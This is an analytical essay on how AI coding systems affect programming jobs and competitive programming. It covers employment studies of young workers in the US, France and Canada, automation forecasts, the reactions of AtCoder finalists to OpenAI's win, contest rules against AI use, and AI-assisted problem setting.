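IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Nearly thirty years later, chess still has professional players, sponsors and a large online audience. People often mention this to reassure programmers.

The comparison with chess works for competitive programming, which is also a sport, but works badly for software. Chess fans pay to watch people play, and most would rather watch two grandmasters than two engines, even though the engines play better moves. A shop owner who buys a checkout system wants it to charge customers only once for each purchase. If a machine can produce the same system for less money, the owner has little reason to pay extra for one written by people.

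Some buyers want a person involved. A bank, for instance, may need someone to answer for a mistake. But one engineer might be able to take responsibility for the work of many agents, so this demand could support far fewer jobs than writing code did.

Few chess players make a living from playing, while software employs millions of people. Audiences couldn't pay for that many programmers, even if watching them became very popular.

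A better comparison is opening preparation in chess, where professionals want good moves and don't care where they come from. They used to rely on human analysis to check whether a new move was sound, and now they use an engine. The top players still employ human assistants, partly to decide which positions are worth analysing and what a particular opponent will find awkward. Engineers who direct coding agents are in a fairly similar position.

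Chess also shows that such partnerships can stop being useful. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online "freestyle" tournament, in which players could consult engines. Their opponents included grandmasters with engines of their own, but the amateurs were evidently better at using the software. Engines have improved so much since then that a person can add very little to the choice of a move. The assistants are still useful because they know things about the opponent that aren't on the board. Engineers may likewise stay useful for as long as they know things about a business that its agents can't find out.

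### What has happened to jobs

If programmers were no longer worth employing, employment figures should eventually show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending on how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper. Suppose ten programmers build 100 features a year and AI doubles what each can do. The work would need only seven or eight programmers if lower prices led customers to order 150 features a year, but 15 if they ordered 300.

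The three Stanford researchers used records from ADP, a US payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how readily a language model could automate their tasks.

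They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Even in the most exposed group of occupations, it grew by about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the exposed jobs at the end and 110 in the others, so the researchers put young people's employment in exposed jobs 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of those they had, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

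Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In customer service, for example, older workers' employment stayed fairly stable or grew, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. This suggests that employers still need people for the work but see less value in hiring beginners than before.

A possible reason, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is that AI may be better at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach than knowledge that comes from experience. Most contest techniques can be written down and taught, but knowing why the shop's checkout works the way it does often comes from experience.

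The gap may have other causes, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI is responsible. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

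Other details fit an AI explanation better. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is premature to blame AI. It studies 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and finds that the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be jobs that people can do from home. Remote work spread at around the same time, and it could reduce junior hiring by itself, for instance because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after controlling for remote work, so the disagreement is partly about how well anyone can separate the effects of AI and remote work.

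The fall in young workers' employment also began too early to be easily explained by AI doing their jobs. *You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records on workers aged 22 to 24. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because hiring began to drop immediately. But the tools of early 2023 could do far less than today's, and METR's trial found that AI was still slowing experienced developers down in early 2025. Firms may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or for unrelated reasons.

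### Hiring in France and Canada

In France too, the change shows up more in hiring than in the number of people employed. *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published on 8 October 2026, reports that firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

The study covers permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% after November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, against 7.5% in the least exposed. The drop in the exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

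To see how these changes nearly cancel out, take an occupation with 1,000 young employees, where 200 join and 200 leave each year:

| | Before | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join each year | 200 | 144 | 185 |
| Leave each year | 200 | 154 | 188 |
| Yearly change in employees | 0 | −10 | −3 |

The exposed occupation loses only 1% of its young employees a year, but it now hires 56 fewer people. Someone looking for a first job would certainly notice the change, though someone who already has a job might hardly notice it. Weak hiring may also have caused the fall in departures, since people are less likely to leave when they have few other jobs to go to.

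These studies cover many occupations. In the American data, the gap remains when computer occupations and technology firms are left out, so it isn't due only to what has happened to programmers. The most exposed jobs in the French study include translators, interpreters and journalists.

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) uses data from Statistics Canada's monthly labour force survey. From November 2022 to December 2025, coding jobs such as software engineering and web design grew at about the same rate as other jobs. The growth was mainly among people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated.

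That looks like the American pattern, but the rest of the Canadian results make AI a less convincing explanation. Employment rose by about 5% among people aged 15 to 29 and 10% among those aged 30 to 49. Within each age group, the differences between more and less exposed jobs weren't statistically significant. If AI were the main problem for young Canadians, those in exposed jobs should have done clearly worse than other young workers. Mehdi and Frenette also mention rapid immigration, the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic, and trade tensions with the United States.

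The Canadian study also gives a reason to be careful with exposure scores. Its index puts software engineers and data-entry clerks in the same category, jobs that AI is supposedly more likely to replace than to assist. Clerical jobs have generally declined over time, but coding jobs have kept growing. The study also notes that AI systems need software engineers to maintain and improve them.

Few Canadian businesses surveyed in 2024 and 2025 had cut jobs because of AI. About 12% used it to produce goods or services, and about 6% of those said they had reduced employment as a result, which is less than 1% of all businesses. These answers are old given how fast AI changes, and they leave out businesses that lost work to a competitor with better tools.

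In November, CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported that a newer Statistics Canada study had reached a similar conclusion. Young people may find it harder to get a job, but AI isn't necessarily the reason. The Bank of Canada also sees no broad change in the labour market so far, though it thinks people may find it harder than in 2019 to get work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

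The AtCoder result can't have caused any of the changes measured in these data, because the finals were in July and the data end earlier. The American payroll records end in June 2026, the French data in March 2026 and the Canadian survey data in December 2025. Later figures won't isolate the result's effect, because companies make hiring decisions based on the tools they can buy, and OpenAI was about to release a comparable model whether or not it won in Tokyo.

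### How long "not yet" might last

Two forecasts from November 2026 give very different impressions of how long programmers have. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

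The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel's date is when AI will equal the best people, while Erdil's median is when it can take over the work completely. AI could match the best engineers in 2030 and still take years to replace all the others, because companies would have to give it access to their systems, learn when to trust it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The two forecasters probably disagree about how fast AI will improve, but by less than the ten-year gap between their dates suggests.

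AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. That progress is a good guide to every field only if it carries over from work where a computer can check the answer to work where nobody can be sure of the answer for months. Software engineering includes both kinds of work. AI already does well when a program has thorough tests, so a forecast based on mathematics is more convincing for that part of the job than for deciding what to build.

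Erdil's median of 2040 only makes sense if something is likely to delay full automation for a long time, even though AI is already so good at many tasks. The delay could come from abilities that models still lack, or from the time it takes to reorganise companies around them. But the forecast is less reassuring than the date suggests, because a median of 2040 means a 50% chance that full automation comes sooner. If an intelligence explosion before 2029 would lead to full automation by 2040, that accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points, and slower routes account for the other 30.

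Someone who starts work as a programmer at 22 in 2026 will be 26 in 2030 and 36 in 2040. On either forecast, full automation could easily arrive before they retire.

Neither forecast gives a date when programmers will stop being worth employing. Many could reach that point well before full automation if a few engineers with agents can build all the software customers want. It could also come later than we would expect from AI's progress alone, if cheaper software leads customers to order much more of it and agents still need people to direct them.

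## How finalists and competitive programmers reacted

Before the 2026 finals, AtCoder gave the finalists a questionnaire about their habits, favourite problems and hopes for the contest. Twenty of the 24 answered at least one question, and three of them mentioned AI models as rivals or colleagues.

### What the finalists hoped for

In AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English*, which contains the algorithm finalists' answers, ksun48 of Canada gave "Lose gracefully to LLMs" (large language models) as an aspiration. ksun48 had qualified second, only 11 points behind Korotkevich, so the answer didn't come from expecting to do badly against the other finalists. It may have been partly a joke, since ksun48 also listed "Overdosing on caffeine and adrenaline" as a pre-contest routine.

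ecnerwala of the United States, who had won an earlier final, wrote "Win it all!". That doesn't necessarily mean ecnerwala expected to beat the AI, because the humans were also playing for a championship of their own.

Other algorithm finalists seemed more worried about the problems. Kevin090228 of China hoped to solve at least one, and peti1234 hoped for "a positive score".

The heuristic finalists had competed against machines more recently. In AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English*, nikaj of Georgia, who had the highest rating in the division, gave "Not letting AI win" as an aspiration. yosupo, the highest-placed human in the contest that Sakana AI's agent won, answered only the question about which competitive programmers deserved respect, replying that ChatGPT Pro was now on the list.

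The other finalists didn't mention their AI opponent. terry_u16, the human runner-up in 2025, was aiming for the championship, and yokozuna57 liked "Problems that only I can solve". AtCoder hadn't asked about AI, so the omission is weak evidence of what they expected.

### After the defeat

The finalists seem to have said very little in public about losing. The organisers' best-known response was the pair of "humanity surrenders" awards, a joke about the prize nobody had won. On OpenAI's side, Minaiev had expected a perfect score and was surprised mainly by how hard the last two problems were.

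Most of the expert comment came from Dębiak, who didn't compete in 2026 but followed the finals and posted about them on X. In 2025 he had announced that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". After the 2026 heuristic contest he wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors", according to Understanding AI. He meant this fairly literally, since he guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to catch up. This is one person's opinion, but few people know as well what it takes to beat such a system.

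Dębiak's longer explanations of what humans contribute date from his 2025 win. *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026), a Korean newspaper profile, describes how he won. The problem was to send robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. A program could move robots in groups or one at a time, and could add walls before they started.

Dębiak thought ten hours was too short to write a method that planned the groups, routes and walls together. He treated the robots as a single group on a fixed route and had the program improve only the walls. At the end, the program individually moved any robots that had missed their destinations. He preferred simple methods because he could test them quickly and would lose less time if the idea was wrong.

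He told the Polish news agency PAP that he relied on intuition built up over years of solving problems. While other contestants filled several pages with calculations, he had one sheet with a few doodles.

홍 reports that Dębiak warned against drawing firm conclusions from one contest and pointed out that AI can try changes in many directions at once. Dębiak didn't treat the win as proof of a lasting human advantage.

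He also told PAP that even if AI eventually wrote all the code, people would still define what to build. The defeat in Tokyo doesn't contradict that, because AtCoder defined the task for both sides.

### Whether the sport needs humans to be the best

Competitive programmers had started arguing about the future of their sport long before the Tokyo contest. In a September 2024 Codeforces post that began "You all went crazy", Um_nik, one of the site's strongest contestants, criticized people who wanted problem setters to make every problem too hard for AI. "Competitive programming should be fun for HUMANS, not inaccessible to AI", Um_nik wrote.

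The post's example was a popular easy problem whose solution is to print the input unchanged. The fun is in realising that this works. An AI could easily guess the answer, so a rule against problems that AI can solve would have excluded the problem.

Some readers agreed and compared the sport to chess or weightlifting. One wrote that people still go to the gym although machines can lift tons. On this view, the result in Tokyo doesn't diminish the contestants, because a puzzle is just as enjoyable when a computer can solve it faster.

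Others replied that this was easy for a top contestant to say. One of them had solved three problems in a contest the year before, finished around 2,000th and gained 100 rating points. Now solving three meant finishing around 4,000th and losing points, which the contestant blamed on cheats and compared to a runner getting faster in training but losing every race to people who are doping. Another reader admitted to not enjoying the problems much and taking part only for the competition.

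Um_nik answered that competition mattered too, but less than the problems. Um_nik had tested many Codeforces contests before they opened to the public, solving the problems without a ranking or an audience.

Both sides can be right, because people get different things from the sport. Competitors can still enjoy problems and compare themselves with other people despite OpenAI's system. An undetected AI user in the same contest spoils only the comparison. People who secretly use similar systems at home are therefore a greater threat to competition than the system in Tokyo, which everyone knew was a machine.

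### AI in online contests

AtCoder has tightened its rules repeatedly as models have improved. The first restrictions appeared in AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* (2024) and covered only its Beginner Contests. Contestants could not paste a problem statement into an AI model, but they could still describe what they needed in their own words and use the answer.

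That compromise lasted about five months. In November, AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement* (2024) tightened the rules and extended them to the harder Regular Contests. AtCoder wrote that AI wasn't yet significantly affecting ratings overall, but that users were dissatisfied and their enjoyment had "greatly diminished".

This partly supports Um_nik, who had argued that the panic about AI was doing more damage than AI itself. But if contestants can't tell who is cheating, they have reason to suspect any surprising result, including honest ones.

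AtCoder allowed AI in its hardest algorithm series, the Grand Contests, and planned to set only problems that AI couldn't solve, an approach Um_nik disliked. It also allowed AI for a time in the upper division of the Regular Contests. According to AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*, it stopped doing so once models could solve a significant portion of the division's easier problems.

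AI reached the Grand Contests on 28 September 2025, when one solved a 1,400-point problem, the third of four in one of the contests. maroonrk (2025) apologised to the contestants in *AtCoder Grand Contest 073 Announcement*. maroonrk, who later wrote the algorithm problems for Tokyo, had tried the problem on a version of GPT-5 before the contest. As far as maroonrk knew, only paid AI plans could solve it, which made things worse.

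The contest also counted towards places in the 2026 finals. Someone who would have won a Grand Contest but finished second to a contestant with a better AI plan would have earned 75 points instead of 100. Three of the 2026 algorithm finalists, including tour1st, qualified with 114 points. With 25 fewer, any of them would have tied with the last person AtCoder invited, who got in only because others were missing.

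Within a week, AtCoder extended its ban on AI, with the exception for translation, to the Grand Contests.

Codeforces has had a similar rule since September 2024. MikeMirzayanov, who runs the site, wrote that it covers everyone in a rated contest, including those who aren't competing for a place. They may have AI translate a problem but not interpret or summarise it. Outside contests, they can use AI however they like.

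Such rules are hard to enforce. Before AI, a weak contestant who wanted to cheat had to find a strong one willing to share solutions during the contest. *Navigating competitive programming in the era of LLMs*, an August 2025 blog post by a former ICPC World Finals contestant, points out that cheaters now only have to ask ChatGPT. The post suggests supervision as a possible answer and mentions that the Universal Cup, a team competition, has started requiring contestants to record their screens. Recording makes cheating harder, but it doesn't show whether a contestant is using a separate device, such as a phone.

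Stronger models have also given the best contestants reason to worry about cheats. In the 2024 Codeforces argument, readers assumed that cheats hardly affected them, because the AI of the time couldn't solve the hardest problems. Now a cheat with access to a system like the one that won in Tokyo could finish above anyone. Onsite finals are much better protected, since the organisers can watch everyone, but AtCoder chooses its finalists from online contests.

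### Two divisions

AtCoder took longer to restrict AI in its heuristic contests. Its June 2025 rules described ordinary AI help as a welcome way to support creativity and banned only automated trial and error. In July 2026, it initially planned to ban AI from short contests but keep allowing ordinary chat services in long ones, even if a service tested and improved its own code. It reasoned that users can't easily tell what such a service is doing internally.

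On 30 July, three weeks after the finals, AtCoder withdrew the second part of that plan and asked users for their views instead. Its reasons concerned AI services that anyone can buy rather than OpenAI's win.

AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposed a human-only division and a division with AI. Contestants in both would work on the same problem and appear in the same standings, with a mark beside each name and separate ratings for each division. People in the human-only division couldn't use AI even to review their code or analyse their scores. They could still use it for unrelated work during the contest, which matters because long contests can last for days and many contestants have jobs.

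AtCoder did not ban AI completely, although that would have been simpler. Long contests involve a lot of code, and it feared that a ban would put off people who program with AI every day.

Short contests will have no AI division. They need less code, so competing without AI is less of a burden. AtCoder also thought it would be hard to set problems for people with and without AI. Those without it would struggle with problems designed for people who have it, and the usual kind of problem would leave someone with an expensive AI plan little to contribute.

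The second difficulty could also affect long contests, and AtCoder has proposed rules for the AI division to limit it. Contestants could use services sold to the general public but not dedicated systems that automatically write, test and improve solutions. The survey lists Sakana AI's winning agent as an example of a system that would be prohibited. AtCoder proposed this because it wants humans to compete at solving problems rather than at developing AI systems.

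That distinction will be hard to maintain if ordinary chat services work much like the banned systems. AtCoder left open whether people could use a service that repeatedly tests and improves the code it writes, and said it would update the rules as AI developed.

The survey closed on 17 August. AtCoder doesn't seem to have published the results, but it soon said it was planning the two divisions. It also wrote that it didn't want to tighten the rules every time AI improved, because it expects people to write less and less code by hand.

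AtCoder is also considering making its onsite contests, including the world finals, human-only, or allowing AI under much stricter limits than in the online division. Under either rule, the finalists in Tokyo would not face anything like OpenAI's system unless AtCoder held another exhibition match.

AtCoder has also set up a programme to license users' submitted code for AI training. Users can opt out for all their submissions or for individual ones, and AtCoder gave them a month to change their settings before the programme applied. It wrote that nobody should have to allow AI training to take part in contests. But the code of users who miss the notice can still end up in the training data.

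### What happened when a contest allowed everything

ISUCON, the Japanese contest in speeding up a web service, let its 2026 teams use AI without restrictions. The problem setters tried to leave room for human judgement, but the winner let Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code work alone for the eight hours of the contest, as laiso (2026) recounts in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*.

The winner was kawasy, a former chief technology officer of Wantedly, who had spent more than three months building and testing a harness for the tool. kawasy tried different combinations of tools on old ISUCON problems, wrote new practice problems, and designed a way to score each attempt. The preparations also included a program that used past scores and the remaining time to determine when to stop making scored runs.

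During the contest, the agent removed the service's database and kept the data in the servers' memory. One server put all changes in order so that the others could apply them in the same sequence. The problem setters had intended a similar design, so the agent evidently found the information it needed.

laiso, a Japanese blogger, thought that people were paying too much attention to the eight hours and too little to the three months. By that account, a human still won ISUCON, but by designing the system beforehand rather than by working on the problem. It's a real skill, and closer to what OpenAI's engineers did for Tokyo than to what the finalists did there.

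This is the kind of contest AtCoder wants to avoid. The organizers of an unrestricted contest don't have to police anyone, and the contest rewards a skill that employers may well want. But a contestant who loves working through hard problems would have had nothing to do all day, and one who couldn't afford months of testing would have started far behind.

### Learning and hiring

People also disagree about whether contest practice is still useful outside the sport. The former ICPC finalist, who teaches competitive programming, wrote a post before the Tokyo defeat, having already decided that AI was the better contestant. In the finalist's view, contests used to teach concrete programming skills, such as debugging quickly and finding the unusual cases that break a program. Now they offer only practice in critical thinking, which the finalist admits is a vague benefit. The finalist speculates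 that students who mainly want to learn critical thinking may return to mathematics contests.

Ratings earned with AI are a more immediate problem for employers, because some technology start-ups and trading firms use Codeforces ratings and olympiad results to find talented programmers. The former finalist, whose rating of about 2100 to 2200 is in around the top 1% of users, worries about what such a rating will be worth if anyone can get one by pasting problems into an AI.

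Even a little cheating can make a rare credential unreliable. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 10 of them could reach a rating of 2100 honestly. If 2% of the other 990 reach it with AI, the company sees about 30 high ratings, and only a third are genuine. Results from supervised contests don't have this weakness, so companies that still care about contest skill have good reason to rely more on them.

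A genuine rating may also be worth less now, because a company that can buy the skill cheaply has less reason to hire for it. The strongest remaining argument is that people who have practised solving problems are better at judging what an AI gives them. Dębiak's intuition came from about 20 years of contests, and 홍 concludes that such experience keeps its value even if AI and humans change places in the rankings. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, but the sport offers a good example.

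On 27 November and 4 December 2026, members of traP, a student club at the Institute of Science Tokyo, held two online contests with problems they had written. In *【writeup】作問ハッカソン 2026 を開催しました！！*, n3 (2026) describes testing all of the problems, often with help from AI.

In one case an AI model found a much faster method than the author had in mind, so the club made the problem harder. For another problem, n3 kept suggesting new games and having AI try to solve them until one seemed suitable. For a third, n3 passed the tests with AI-written code, then worked with the problem's author and AI to make sure the tests would reject wrong solutions.

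The most striking example was a version of Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing stones from piles. In this version, a player can't take more stones than the smallest pile contains. n3 had once worked out by hand who wins with two piles, but had given up on three or more. An AI model identified the general case as an unsolved research problem and provided a paper about it. n3 then gave the problem to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which solved it using the proof-checking program Lean.

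Codex solved the game with a long list of separate cases. While discussing this solution with the AI, n3 noticed that a finite automaton could solve the game instead. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a few states it is in. Contestants already knew the technique from an earlier AtCoder problem, so the club could use the game, with a small extra rule, as the last and supposedly hardest problem of the first contest.

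n3's experience was also useful when the AI was wrong. It rated one problem in the second contest as easy enough to come about third, and n3 dismissed this as nonsense, because the solution needed a technique that AtCoder normally reserves for harder problems.

In these contests, AI did some of the hardest mathematics, and people decided which problems would be interesting and fair for other people to solve. n3 had entered an AtCoder Beginner Contest instead of finishing the account, and apologised for publishing it late.
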